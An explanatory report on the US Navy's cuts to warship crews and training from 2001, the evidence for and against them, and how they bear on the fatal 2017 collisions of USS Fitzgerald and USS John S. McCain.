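# US Navy Crew Cuts and the 2017 Fitzgerald and McCain Collisions

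## What were the two collisions, and how does a US warship keep watch?

In the summer of 2017, two US Navy destroyers collided with merchant ships in the western Pacific, and 17 sailors died. USS Fitzgerald and the container ship ACX Crystal collided at about 1:30 a.m. on 17 June, about 56 nautical miles southwest of the naval base at Yokosuka, Japan, killing seven of the Fitzgerald's sailors. USS John S. McCain and the tanker Alnic MC collided at 5:24 a.m. on 21 August in the Singapore Strait, killing ten of the McCain's sailors. More than 200 vessels pass through the strait each day.

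Both warships were Arleigh Burke-class destroyers from the mid-1990s, each 505 feet long with about 300 sailors aboard and Yokosuka as its home port, according to the U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*. In both collisions the merchant ship's bulbous bow, a rounded projection below the waterline, tore a hole in the destroyer's hull, and the sea flooded a compartment where sailors slept. On the Fitzgerald, 28 of the 35 people in the compartment escaped. Survivors estimated that it had almost filled within 30 to 60 seconds. On the McCain, two of the 12 people inside escaped, and another 48 sailors needed medical treatment. No one died on either merchant ship. Damage exceeded $100 million for the McCain and was about $225,000 for the tanker, according to *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, a summary from the National Transportation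 Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US accident investigator.

The Navy had already had two lesser accidents in the region that year. On 31 January the cruiser USS Antietam was anchoring in Tokyo Bay when wind and current pushed it toward a shoal, and both its propellers struck the bottom. On 9 May the cruiser USS Lake Champlain, which was escorting an aircraft carrier, turned in front of the South Korean fishing vessel Nam Yang 502, which hit it amidships. The U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017) examined all four accidents and concluded that in each one the sailors on the bridge and those in the combat information center, the room where sailors track surrounding ships and aircraft by sensor, had failed to work as a team.

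The Navy began shrinking its ships' crews in 2001, under a programme called optimal manning, and began enlarging them again in 2010. Whether the cuts contributed to those sailors' deaths depends partly on what the people on duty do, and partly on how the Navy decides how many of them a ship needs.

### The watch

A watch is a timed shift at a post that must be staffed, and the sailor who stands it is a watchstander. The U.S. Navy (2012) lays down the rules in its manual of standard organization and regulations. The number of posts depends on how ready for combat the ship has to be. At general quarters the whole crew goes to assigned stations. In ordinary peacetime cruising nobody staffs the weapons, and the aim is to run the ship safely with as few people on watch as that allows. The posts that matter most for avoiding a collision are these:

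| Post | What the watchstander does |
|---|---|
| Officer of the deck | Has charge of the ship and its safe movement during the watch, and reports to the captain |
| Junior officer of the deck | Assists the officer of the deck |
| Conning officer | Gives the spoken orders for steering and speed |
| Helmsman | Steers the ordered course |
| Lee helmsman | Passes the ordered speed to the engines |
| Boatswain's mate of the watch | Supervises the lookouts and other enlisted sailors on the watch |
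| Quartermaster of the watch | Helps with navigation and keeps the log |
| Lookouts | Search the sea and sky by eye and report what they see |
| Combat information center watch officer | Supervises the sailors who track other vessels, and advises the bridge on how to avoid them |
| Tactical action officer (when assigned) | Runs the combat information center and directs the ship's defence for the captain |
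| After steering | Takes over the steering from a separate station if the bridge loses control of it |

The captain is always responsible for the ship but is not always on the bridge, so standing orders tell the officer of the deck when to call the captain. The officer of the deck has several independent ways to learn that another ship is coming too close: looking out of the window, reading the radar, or hearing from a lookout or the combat information center. The watch officer in the center must combine information from radar, sonar, radio and lookouts, and must recommend changes of course or speed when a collision threatens.

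Each of these overlapping checks takes people, but the rules allow a ship to use fewer. In good conditions, other qualified watchstanders on the bridge may take over the forward lookout's job. One sailor can work both the helm and the lee helm, as a single helmsman was doing on the McCain until about five minutes before the collision. The same manual forbids giving watchstanders any other duty that might distract them, and requires them to have enough training for a post before they are assigned to it. When a department has too few people for its stations, the ship's second-in-command may draft sailors from other departments.

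The captain can add people to the watch in difficult waters. A "modified navigation detail" reinforces the watch near shallow water. On the McCain, it added one officer to check the navigation and another to track other ships. A "sea and anchor detail" is used in narrow channels and harbour entrances, and adds sailors specially qualified in navigation and ship handling. Both details draw on the same crew, so some of these sailors have to leave their ordinary work or get up from sleep.

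A watch normally lasts four hours. The standard day starts with the mid watch at midnight and runs in four-hour blocks, except that two short "dog watches" split the period from 4 p.m. to 8 p.m. With these seven watches divided among three groups of watchstanders, or sections, each section moves along by one watch a day, so nobody gets the midnight shift every night. Each sailor averages eight hours on watch a day with three sections and twelve with two. When a ship has too few qualified people for a post, the qualified sailors therefore spend more hours on watch. Captains may vary the pattern. The Fitzgerald's watch ran from 10 p.m. to 2 a.m., so the collision happened in its last half hour.

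The Navy has a fixed routine for handing over the watch. Replacements arrive half an hour early to read the logs and learn the situation. Most watchstanders hand over at a quarter to the hour and supervisors on the hour, and two key people in the same area may never hand over at the same time. The stated reason is that a watch is much less able to cope with an emergency during a handover.

The sailors who stand watch also maintain and repair the ship, so a crew has to be large enough to do both. The watch a sailor stands may have little to do with the trade the Navy trained them in.

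### How the Navy arrives at a crew

The Navy determines the size of a crew in four steps, described in *Military Readiness* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

1. **Measure the workload.** Analysts from the Navy Manpower Analysis Center visit ships, list the tasks that the crew must do to carry out the ship's missions, and judge who should do them. They count only work at sea, because the Navy assumes that a ship in port has less to do.
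2. **Convert it into a requirement.** A computer model turns the hours of work into a number of sailors of given skills and ranks. This number is the requirement.
3. **Fund part of it.** Navy personnel officials estimate how much money there will be and decide which required positions it can cover. A position that they agree to fund becomes an authorized position.
4. **Assign sailors.** A distribution office fills the authorized positions with the people it has, weighing the skills each job needs, the ships' deployment schedules and the sailors' own preferences.

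The second step depends on an assumption called the standard workweek, the number of hours per week that each sailor is assumed to have for required work. This planning figure does not bind captains when they set working hours, and the Navy does not present it as a limit of human endurance. But raising it directly reduces the number of sailors a ship is calculated to need. A hypothetical ship with 6,000 hours of work a week requires 100 sailors if each supplies 60 hours, but 80 if each supplies 75. The actual increase in 2002 was smaller, from 67 hours to 70, and the Navy reduced other allowances in the model at the same time.

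The later steps usually lower the number further. Authorized positions can match the full requirement, but only if there is enough money to fund them all. The number of sailors assigned is generally lower still, because the Navy has fewer people available than positions to fill, and illness and administrative problems keep some of those people from serving. Suppose that the Navy funds 95 of the invented ship's 100 required positions and finds 88 sailors to fill them. The ship is seven sailors short of its funded positions and twelve short of its required ones. If the planners had assumed 75 hours, the same 88 sailors would have been eight more than the ship required.

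So calling a ship "fully manned" means little unless the requirement is also given. Cutting the requirement can even make a ship look better staffed, because the target falls along with the crew. The workload model also covers only enlisted sailors, including helmsmen and lookouts. The Navy uses other methods to set its requirement for officers, including those who serve as officer of the deck.

### Who investigated, and what they were asked

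The Navy ran three inquiries into each collision. Admiral John Richardson, who led the service as Chief of Naval Operations, kept the command and admiralty investigations under legal privilege because lawsuits were likely. The third inquiry was meant only to establish that the sailors had died in the line of duty, so that their families could receive compensation. The Navy prepared the collision reports of October 2017 for publication in place of the privileged files. It had a legal interest in the outcome, though it criticized its own crews severely in the reports. It deliberately left out whatever the merchant ships did wrong.

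A second Navy inquiry, the Comprehensive Review, was meant to find the systemic causes behind the year's accidents, according to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Releases Results of the Comprehensive Review of Surface Force Incidents* (2017). The Navy's second-ranking officer assigned it to Fleet Forces Command, whose commander, Admiral Phil Davidson, led the review. His team had 60 days to examine the training of individuals and whole crews, the certification of ships for their missions (especially those based in Japan), how commanders employed ships and managed risk, and the condition and usefulness of navigation and other electronic equipment. Crew size was not on the list, but the reviewers did mention it, writing that direct readiness funding for the Japan-based ships had not contributed to the accidents, "with the exception of manpower".

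In September 2017, Richard Spencer, the civilian Secretary of the Navy, ordered a separate Strategic Readiness Review from an independent team. The team had 90 days to examine conditions in the Navy over the previous 30 years. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Releases Strategic Readiness Review* (2017) lists manning trends among the subjects the team analysed, along with budgets, career patterns, training, the pace of operations and the introduction of new technology. Of the Navy's inquiries after the collisions, this one had the clearest mandate to examine the effects of the crew cuts.

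Outside the Navy, the NTSB had to determine a probable cause for each collision and recommend ways to prevent another. The Coast Guard carried out the investigations on its behalf. The NTSB examined both ships in each case. Among the factors contributing to the Fitzgerald collision, it listed the ACX Crystal's watch officer, who was slow to detect the destroyer and then did too little to avoid a collision. Singapore's Ministry of Transport published a safety investigation of the McCain collision that also examined the conduct of both crews.

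GAO audits programmes and does not investigate accidents. In 2009 the House Armed Services Committee told it to review the training, size, composition and capabilities of the Navy's ship crews. In response, GAO examined whether the Navy had used valid assumptions when it decided how to crew its cruisers and destroyers, and whether it had measured the effects of its changes to training. Its auditors analysed nine years of Navy staffing data and spoke to sailors on 11 ships.

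## How did the Navy cut its crews, and on what evidence?

People are the largest single cost of owning a warship. According to GAO's *Military Personnel* (2003), running and supporting a ship takes about 65 percent of what the Navy spends on it from design to disposal. About half of that goes to personnel, which is roughly as much as the Navy spends on building the ship (about 30 percent of the total).

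By 2000 the Navy was short of money. Its budget had fallen by about 40 percent since 1985, and it had lost more than 200,000 sailors in ten years, according to *The Unresourced Burden on United States Navy Sailors at Sea* (Fletcher, 2018), a naval officer's thesis on why sailors work longer hours than the Navy plans for. The Navy also wanted a fleet of 375 ships, but at the rate it planned to buy them it could sustain about 259. Admiral Vern Clark, who became Chief of Naval Operations in 2000, set out to find part of the money by employing fewer people, according to Corrigan's *The US Navy Experiment in Optimal Manning*. Corrigan, an officer studying at the Canadian Forces College, wrote the paper while the experiment was still running.

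Some critics also believed that ships carried people out of habit. Fletcher retells a story, published in 1995 by Robert Bost and two colleagues, about an Army gun crew in which five soldiers fired the weapon and a sixth stood by. The sixth soldier's job had once been to hold the horses. After someone worked this out, the Army still took several years to remove the post.

In the same year, an advisory committee told the Navy that it could run its existing ships with significantly smaller crews. The Navy began testing the idea in 1996 on the cruiser USS Yorktown, in a project called Smart Ship. The project removed about 15 percent of the crew and added automation, including a system that made many scheduled repairs unnecessary by monitoring the condition of machinery. *Inside the Black Box*, by Moore, Hattiangadi and colleagues (2002) at the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organization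 that advises the Navy, cited the trial as confirmation that such cuts were feasible. It noted that Yorktown had won awards for retaining sailors and for its material condition, but acknowledged that nobody had studied the ship's readiness or performance empirically. Yorktown's formal crew requirement fell to 337 sailors, which was only 6 percent below the average of 358 for ships of its class, although the trial had removed about 15 percent of the crew.

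Moore and colleagues cited a 1997 analysis by William Sims, which concluded that the Navy would reduce its crews more by reorganizing work schedules and cutting watch posts than by installing information technology. Sims wrote that new technology might still help by providing "a rationale for watch-standing reductions that could have been made anyway".

In 2003, GAO backed smaller crews for ships that the Navy was still designing. It estimated that crewing a planned new destroyer with 150 people, instead of the 365 on an Arleigh Burke-class ship, would save about $600 million per ship over 35 years. It recommended analysing every task at the start of the design and assigning it to a person, a machine or software, whichever was most cost-effective. But it warned that the new destroyer relied on labour-saving technologies that were not yet mature. The Navy's own analyses showed that decisions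 made before full development begins determine about 85 percent of a ship's lifetime cost. On cruisers and destroyers already at sea, the Navy had far less room to reduce the crew's work through design, so it had to rely more on changing procedures.

### The pilots on Mobile Bay and Milius

In October 2001 the Navy started pilot projects on the cruiser USS Mobile Bay and the destroyer USS Milius, to find out whether different watch arrangements and better use of technology could reduce the work at sea. Clark described optimal manning as "neither minimal manning, nor even reduced manning", and defined the right crew as the one needed to carry out the ship's missions. Corrigan describes the changes aboard:

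- A single "bridge specialist" took over the posts of boatswain's mate of the watch, quartermaster of the watch and signalman.
- One damage control team, in place of three, would fight a fire in a main engineering space, with heavier reliance on alarms and fire-suppressing gas.
- Video cameras replaced some round-the-clock watches.
- Teams based ashore took over some preventive maintenance, which had the potential to cut the crew's share by at least a quarter.
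- Pay and personnel work moved ashore, a stamp machine replaced the postal clerk, and sailors served their own meals.

The Navy cut most of the positions by moving the work ashore, and fewer by automating it. The bridge specialist was an exception, because that change gave one person the work of three: supervising the lookouts, helping with navigation and keeping the log, and handling visual signals.

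The first results were encouraging. Mobile Bay left San Diego in July 2002 for a six-month deployment to the Persian Gulf with 60 fewer people, a cut of about 20 percent. Its sailors boarded more than 120 merchant vessels and re-enlisted at a record rate. Milius lost 53 positions, and Clark praised the ship publicly. In a second experiment, on the East Coast, the Navy removed 78 positions from the destroyer USS Mahan and 35 from the cruiser USS Monterey. People outside the ships had to take over work from only 17 of those 113 positions. The two crews either absorbed the remaining work or stopped doing it.

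Corrigan thought the experiment was working but doubted how widely the results would apply. The Navy had chosen the ships, and its most senior officer was watching them. Corrigan believed success required captains who would stake their careers on it and crews who would refuse to let their ship fail. Without that devotion, a ship might appear to succeed only until its next change of crew. The pilot ships had also operated within reach of friendly shore bases, so nobody knew what would happen without that support.

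In March 2004 the Navy extended the scheme to its other cruisers and destroyers. It combined some watch stations, giving one person the tasks of several, and eliminated the port and starboard lookouts in typical conditions at sea. The officer of the deck still had the other ways to detect ships, but in those conditions two fewer people were searching the sea by eye.

Filling a watch post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or three sailors standing 56 hours each, so deleting one post saves more than one sailor. Moore and colleagues found that watches made up 35 percent of the workload on an Arleigh Burke-class destroyer but accounted for 85 percent of its enlisted positions, because the sailors who stood watch did most of the other work in their remaining hours. Making the crew much smaller therefore required cutting watch posts.

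In 2010, GAO gave the Navy credit for the pilot programs. To check that the cuts would not harm the ships' capabilities, the Navy had analysed jobs and studied how sailors worked. But it had not checked its long-standing assumption that a ship has more work at sea than in port. Personnel on the 11 ships GAO visited consistently said that their work in port was growing. They had to provide more guards against terrorism, and guard duty required additional training and weapons qualifications. The Navy left this work out of its calculation because it happened in port. Crews also had fewer sailors available in port, since sailors take most of their leave and attend courses there.

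In 2004 the Navy merged its shore workshops with other organizations into seven regional maintenance centers. The centers' staff then declined, and sailors told GAO that some repair work had come back to the ships. This undermined the pilot programs, which had depended on people ashore taking work off the crew. In its 2010 response to GAO's criticism, the Navy agreed to look again at workload reductions that it had "anticipated, but not achieved".

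### The planning figures of February 2002

The Navy lowered its crew requirements before the pilot programs had finished. In February 2002, the manpower office of the Chief of Naval Operations directed the Navy Manpower Analysis Center to change three figures in the model that converts hours of work into the number of sailors needed. The change applied whether or not a ship's workload had fallen.

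| Planning figure | Before | After | Work it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard workweek | 67 hours | 70 hours | All productive work, including watches |
| Productivity allowance | 20 percent | 2 to 8 percent | Unscheduled repairs, cleaning and painting, and support such as food service and administration |
| Make-ready allowance | 30 percent | 15 percent | Preventive maintenance only |

GAO gives February 2002 for all three changes. Fletcher dates the make-ready change to 2001 and the new workweek to June 2002.

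On paper, the Navy took the three extra hours in the workweek from the 14 hours a week it had set aside for training and "service diversion", meaning inspections, sick call, ceremonies and the like. This left 11 hours for those activities and kept total time on duty at 81 hours, with no cut to sleep or free time.

The productivity allowance adds time to a job to account for breaks and delays. The old allowance of 20 percent consisted of 15 percent for fatigue and personal needs, such as drinking water or using the toilet, and 5 percent for delays. The new scale allowed 2 percent for office work in an air-conditioned space and 8 percent for heavy industrial work in hazardous conditions with continued exposure to the weather. Fletcher estimated from engineering standards that an allowance for shipboard work could easily start at around 10 percent (5 for personal needs, 4 for delays and 1 for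 fatigue), which is more than the Navy now allowed for its hardest jobs.

The make-ready allowance covers the time sailors need to fetch manuals, tools and materials, walk to the job and put everything away. Halving it meant assuming they could do this in half the time.

The model works roughly like this:

sailors required = hours of work × (1 + allowance) ÷ standard workweek

A hypothetical ship with 10,000 hours of work a week, all of it covered by the productivity allowance, would need 10,000 × 1.20 ÷ 67, or about 179 sailors, under the old figures. With the new workweek and the highest of the new allowances, it would need 10,000 × 1.08 ÷ 70, or about 154, which is 25 fewer sailors for the same work.

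This overstates the effect, because neither allowance applies to watches. Judging from Moore and colleagues' workload totals, about 5,200 of every 10,000 hours across the fleet were watches, 4,250 were work covered by the productivity allowance, and 550 were preventive maintenance. With that mix, the invented ship would need about 164 sailors under the old figures and 149 under the new ones, a loss of 15 positions, or 9 percent.

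On a real destroyer the effect was probably smaller still. Moore and colleagues tested changes of this kind in a simulation that closely reproduced the Navy's model. Reducing the productivity allowance from 20 percent to 5 percent lowered an Arleigh Burke-class destroyer's requirement from 333 sailors to 327. Raising the workweek from 67 hours to 71 lowered it to 326. The effects are this small because of the watch list. A sailor who stands 56 hours of watch in a 67-hour week has 11 hours left, and those hours were enough to absorb most of the ship's other work. Reducing that work mostly gives sailors more spare time and removes few positions.

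The crew requirement for the destroyer fell by 65 positions between 2001 and 2009. GAO did not report how much of the fall came from optimal manning and how much from the new planning figures. The simulation by Moore and colleagues suggests that the deleted watch posts and tasks accounted for most of it, but they changed only one figure at a time and kept the full watch list. The planning figures may have mattered more once the watch list was shorter, because fewer watchstanders had spare hours to absorb the remaining work.

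### What the Navy had to support the new figures

Under the Navy's own instruction, a requirement should rest on evidence such as engineering studies, job task analysis or observation of people at work. GAO found no evidence that the Navy had done such analysis before it changed the three figures. Navy officials told the auditors they had changed the standards to bring requirements down to the number of positions authorized at the time.

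This reversed the Navy's four-step process, in which the requirement comes first and funding second. Under a 1998 version of the Navy's instruction, which Moore and colleagues quote, planners had to determine requirements without considering funds or the availability of personnel. Congress and the fleet can use a requirement set this way to see how far the money falls short of the work, which they cannot do if planners set it to match the money.

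In their defence, the officials said that the requirements had been too high, since cruisers and destroyers had long operated with fewer sailors than the model called for. GAO itself had lent this some support in 1986, when it suggested that the Navy's method overstated the number of sailors needed and criticized it for counting some time twice by adding one allowance on top of another. The old figures also dated from the 1960s and 1970s, and the study behind the 20 percent allowance had been lost. Moore and colleagues thought that several of the model's inputs needed revalidation, and noted that engineers had never agreed on the right allowance for fatigue.

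Still, sailing with fewer people than the requirement does not show that the requirement is wrong, because the crew may be working longer hours or leaving maintenance undone. Moore and colleagues cited statistical studies that found ships were in better material condition, and readier in other respects, the closer their crews came to the requirement. They took this as a sign that the requirement was generally valid. They saw nothing especially odd in allowances of 20 percent for work as strenuous as a sailor's, and recommended that the Navy time the work to check them.

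The officials also cited a preliminary assessment of the standard workweek, published by the Center for Naval Analyses in January 2001, which they said had found that the 67 hours could be increased. GAO's auditors read the study and found that its workload data came from a single ship. The study also stated that it should not be used to lengthen the workweek for other ships.

Moore, the lead author of that assessment, reported further results with her colleagues in March 2002, a month after the Navy had changed the figure. Sailors in the continuing study averaged 74 hours of productive work a week. This average measured how long crews were already working. It could not establish how long they could work safely or well, so it did not prove that a 70-hour standard was realistic. The long hours could equally have meant that the ships had too few people.

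The Naval Audit Service, the Navy's internal auditor, had reached the same conclusion as GAO five years earlier, reporting in August 2005 that the changes did not rest on verifiable analysis or data. The Navy's personnel office replied that it had requested funding for a formal workweek study in fiscal year 2006. In April 2010 GAO could find no evidence that anyone had carried out the study. The Navy then agreed to conduct a study to validate the standards. According to Fletcher, the Navy restored the make-ready allowance to 30 percent in 2013 and again permitted productivity allowances of up to 20 percent in 2016.

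### The crews of 2001 and 2009

GAO compared the averages for enlisted sailors at the start and end of the period. The number of officers barely changed.

| Enlisted sailors per ship (average) | Cruisers, 2001 | Cruisers, 2009 | Destroyers, 2001 | Destroyers, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 383 | 301 | 324 | 259 |
| Authorized positions | 345 | 295 | 292 | 251 |
| Sailors assigned | 342 | 291 | 290 | 240 |
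| Shortfall against the requirement | 41 | 10 | 34 | 19 |

Between 2001 and 2009, the average destroyer's enlisted crew fell by 50 sailors, or 17 percent. Its recorded shortfall shrank from 34 sailors to 19 because the number of sailors required fell even more. The ship had 90 percent of its required crew in 2001 and 93 percent in 2009. Measured against the 2001 requirement, the 2009 crew would have been 84 sailors short, with 74 percent of the sailors required.

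The numbers also bear on the officials' defence, because matching the requirement to the positions funded in 2001 would have meant cutting the destroyer requirement by only 32, from 324 to 292. The Navy cut twice as many. Authorized positions then fell too, and so did crew sizes. Destroyers had been sailing with about 290 people, so past experience might have justified a crew of that size, but not one of 240. To justify the further reduction, the Navy depended on the pilot programs and on the work actually having been moved off the ship.

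At the end of fiscal year 2009, the Navy had 22 cruisers and 55 destroyers in service. With the average crew sizes of 2001, those ships would have carried about 3,900 more enlisted sailors.

Even the lower number overstates how many people were aboard, because it includes sailors who were away on courses or restricted for medical reasons. During these years the Navy also lent sailors to the Army and Marine Corps for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Fletcher reports that the loans took as much as 1 percent of enlisted sailors, or nearly three people from a crew of 280. The losses fell mostly on the junior ranks. GAO looked for effects in inspection results and serious accidents, but the annual numbers were too small to show a trend.

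### Officer training moves onto the ships

The Navy left the number of officers on each ship almost unchanged, but it gave new ones much less training before they arrived. Until 2003, junior officers bound for a ship first spent six months at the Surface Warfare Officers School in Newport, Rhode Island, where they studied navigation, ship handling, communication, engineering and maintenance, and practised on simulators and small patrol craft. In January 2003 the Navy abolished the course and began sending new officers straight to their first ship with six computer discs, which they had to work through alongside their other duties. Once they had finished the discs and qualified for certain watches, they went to Newport for three weeks.

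School officials told GAO that the change saved about $50 million a year. They also said that new officers now qualified faster, though they based this on a single comparison with earlier years. GAO could not test the claim because the Navy had no baseline from before the change and ships had not sent in all the monthly qualification data they were supposed to report. Cruisers and destroyers sent in only 6 percent of the expected reports in 2005 and 69 percent in 2009. The Navy knew what the training cost and how long it took, but had no measure of how well the officers did their jobs afterwards.

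Enlisted training also moved towards computers. In 2004 a common course, taught partly by computer and partly by instructors, replaced the basic classes at eight engineering schools, and average training time fell from 101 days to 71. In the Navy's only direct comparison, engineering students who took the new curriculum scored higher on a retention test than those who took the old one. But the Navy gave the test only once, soon after training, and not after the sailors had joined their ships. In a 2009 review of computer-based training, the Naval Inspector General found that students' main motivation was to finish quickly, because finishing moved them towards promotion.

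Many leaders on the 11 ships told GAO that people who had learned from a computer needed more teaching once aboard. One officer compared computer training to learning car repair by searching the internet, without a car. Senior enlisted sailors said they were directly supervising, or doing themselves, work that junior sailors used to manage alone. One captain set up a classroom on board to cover what the Newport course had taught. In 2008 the commander of the surface forces ordered a three-week introductory course for new officers at six ports, including Yokosuka, with volunteers as instructors.

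When the Navy abolished the course, it made each ship's crew responsible for teaching new officers the basics, but by 2009 the average destroyer had 50 fewer sailors to share the work. Many of the leaders GAO interviewed said that the smaller crews made on-the-job training harder to provide. Fletcher found that the Navy had made most of its staffing changes in this period independently of one another, and had not sent its new policies through its personnel headquarters to find out how much work they would add for sailors at sea.

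## What did smaller crews do to the ships before 2017?

In April 2008 the Navy's Board of Inspection and Survey, which examines each ship about once every five years, judged the cruiser USS Chosin and the destroyer USS Stout unfit for combat operations. The admirals in charge of Fleet Forces Command and the Pacific Fleet later asked Philip Balisle, a retired vice admiral, to lead a panel investigating why the surface fleet was deteriorating. The Balisle report, which appeared in 2010, concluded that readiness had fallen well below the level needed for reliable, sustained operations at sea.

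### The argument of the Balisle report

Balisle's panel found that over about two decades the Navy had cut crews, schooling, shore workshops and spare parts, usually to save money in the current budget year, and that nobody had added up the effects. It did not blame any single decision. Admiral John Harvey, the head of Fleet Forces Command, was one of the two admirals who had appointed the panel. He told Congress in July 2010, at a hearing published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Fleet Readiness* (2010), that each cut rested on certain assumptions, and that when those assumptions failed, the Navy carried on with the cut anyway.

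Smaller crews depended on help from shore. Harvey had seen that arrangement fail 30 years earlier on the frigate USS McInerney, as a member of its first, deliberately minimal crew. When he took the ship's list of repairs to the workshop in Mayport, Florida, the staff laughed at him and told him it was his problem. He thought the Navy had made the same mistake again.

Representative Gene Taylor read out the panel's account of how the cuts combined to affect the SPY radar, the main air-defence sensor on cruisers and destroyers. A technician with a faulty radar could not get the money for spare parts and had not been fully trained. On a destroyer, the technician often had no one to ask, because the technician was probably the supervisor. The radar therefore stayed faulty, and the panel feared that officers and senior sailors would come to accept poor performance as normal.

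Harvey also suggested why the Navy had not noticed sooner. He thought it watched its submarines and aircraft more closely because a mistake there can kill a crew at once. Vice Admiral Kevin McCoy, whose command oversees ship engineering and maintenance, gave another reason at a July 2011 hearing, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *How Does the Navy Get Ready, and Where Are We Today?* (2012). He said new ships have so much backup equipment that the Navy can neglect their maintenance for years before the effects show.

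Harvey had been Chief of Naval Personnel for two and a half years, so he was criticizing a system he had helped to run. He blamed heavy deployments as well as crew cuts. He told the House Armed Services Committee that 43 percent of the fleet was deployed overseas, a share he had never seen, and that the Navy had concentrated on meeting that demand without considering the long-term consequences. He also insisted that the deployed ships were ready for their missions, and cited the Navy's response to the earthquake in Haiti.

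### Inspections and serious accidents

The panel's explanation was plausible, but GAO could not confirm it from the Navy's records. For cruisers and destroyers, GAO counted the ships that the inspection board had found unfit for sustained combat operations and the number of serious accidents. A Class A accident involves serious injury or at least $1 million in damage, and a Class B accident at least $200,000 in damage.

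| Year | Ships inspected | Ships found unfit | Class A accidents | Class B accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | no data | no data | 1 | 0 |
| 2002 | no data | no data | 2 | 1 |
| 2003 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2004 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2005 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2006 | 11 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 2007 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2008 | 17 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2009 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

GAO found no definite trend in inspection failures or accidents. With so few inspections a year, two or three bad ships can change the failure rate sharply. The accident counts are just as small, and the auditors did not examine each accident, so they could not tell which ones were related to crew size. The Navy was also adding destroyers during these years, which would tend to raise the number of accidents even if each ship stayed as safe as before.

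A second weakness of the inspection results was that a ship could pass because of work its own crew could not have done. Sailors and shore officials told GAO that before the cuts, a cruiser or destroyer crew normally prepared for an inspection by itself. Afterwards the crews were too small, so people from other ships and from shore came aboard to help with repairs and painting. Helpers from other ships left their own crews short-handed.

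Even so, the inspection figures are stronger evidence of a rise in failures than GAO's cautious wording implies. The board failed one ship in 59 inspections from 2003 to 2007, and six in 26 over the next two years. If every inspection had carried the same risk of failure, the chance of at least six of the seven failures falling in those last two years would have been about 3 in 1,000. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence, because the split between the two periods was chosen after the results were known. It also cannot show whether crew cuts, ageing equipment or stricter inspectors caused the rise.

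Crew members told GAO that smaller crews were harming the ships' condition and could eventually lead to more accidents. Destroyer crews said they had once been able to run two stations at a time while taking on supplies from another ship, but could now run only one. The two ships therefore had to steam side by side for longer, which is dangerous.

### The Center for Naval Analyses study

In November 2008 Rear Admiral Kevin Quinn, the deputy commander of the surface forces, warned Navy leaders that the combined cuts were hurting the ships. His command asked the Center for Naval Analyses whether the data supported that view. In *Impact of Manning and Infrastructure Initiatives on the Surface Navy*, Rodney, Bowes and colleagues (2009) first compared what the Navy had planned for each measure with what it had done, then tracked several indicators of readiness from before the cuts until about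 2008.

Destroyers had lost the most people. By March 2009, the older "Flight I" destroyers, including the Fitzgerald and the McCain, averaged 241 enlisted sailors, close to the 235 that USS Milius had at the end of its optimal manning trial.

But a crew that small needed qualified sailors. The 1999 training strategy that introduced the term "optimal manning" called for ships to be fully manned at all times, with sailors who arrived already trained for their jobs. Rodney and colleagues found that the Navy was meeting only 65 to 70 percent of its requirements for sailors with specialist qualifications, about the same as before the cuts. In 2007 the Navy had also begun to lower the rank attached to some positions because it could not afford the more senior sailors, and the first phase alone affected 4,768 positions in the surface force.

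Training ashore had shrunk too. In 2004 the Navy dropped five combat-systems courses, including one in which sailors from the combat information center practised as a team. But the researchers found no evidence that computer-based teaching in the Navy's schools had harmed sailors' skills. An earlier study by the researchers' center had found that sailors taught this way did as well as others in advanced courses and in their later careers. These findings partly contradict what ships' leaders told GAO, though the researchers shared the leaders' concern about training aboard.

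The indicators of readiness pointed in different directions:

| Indicator | What happened |
|---|---|
| Hours crews spent on repairs | Up 75 percent per ship on cruisers, destroyers and frigates since 2000, and doubled per sailor on destroyers |
| Postponed maintenance jobs | Rose sharply over the last four years, mostly among low-priority jobs assigned to the crew |
| Unresolved equipment failures | Stable from 1998 to 2006, then rose sharply |
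| Air-defence exercises | Results worsened |
| Inspections | No trend, but failures in 2008 caused concern |
| Official readiness ratings | No decline, and ratings for personnel improved |

The official ratings are the weakest of these indicators, because the personnel rating compared crew sizes with the reduced number of authorized positions. A destroyer with 240 sailors for 247 positions counted as 97 percent manned and received an excellent rating.

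Most of the doubling in repair work per sailor came from an increase in total repair work rather than from the crew cuts. Had the crews stayed the same size, the hours per sailor would still have risen by about 75 percent. Some of the extra work may have come from the shrinking of shore workshops, and some from the ships' age. McCoy told the House Armed Services Committee in 2011 that the major warships were reaching the middle of their service lives and would need more maintenance.

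Crews seem to have coped with the extra work sensibly. They put off the least important jobs, while the backlog of more important ones stayed fairly constant. But the backlog includes only recorded faults. The Navy's 2017 Comprehensive Review found that surface ship crews had identified, on average, only 18 percent of the faults that the inspection board found. If crews were also missing faults on that scale in the 2000s, the true backlog was much larger than the recorded one, and the records could not show whether smaller crews were missing more.

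The most direct evidence of a link came from equipment failures that a crew could not fix within 48 hours. As the crews of cruisers, destroyers and frigates shrank, the number of unresolved failures in the least serious reporting category rose. The correlation was −0.87, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. But it rested on only nine observations, and the Navy was also cutting its shore workshops over the same years. Anything else that changed steadily in that period could produce a similar correlation. Rodney and colleagues could not separate the effects of individual cuts, and concluded only that there was "some evidence" that the cuts together had reduced readiness.

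Their study does help explain the timing. When the Navy removed a position, the sailor in it usually finished the assignment and was not replaced. The cuts therefore did not take full effect until 2008, when the cluster of failed inspections began. Most of the years in GAO's table were before 2008. In November 2009, the researchers thought the 2008 failures might have been an anomaly, because the 2009 inspections seemed to be going better. GAO's complete count for 2009 turned out to be three unfit ships out of nine.

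### Did the smaller crews save money?

In May 2017, a month before the Fitzgerald collision, GAO published a study of ship operating costs and maintenance backlogs. Spending on personnel had fallen for most ship classes, but higher maintenance costs offset the savings. GAO could not determine how much of the increase in maintenance costs came from smaller crews.

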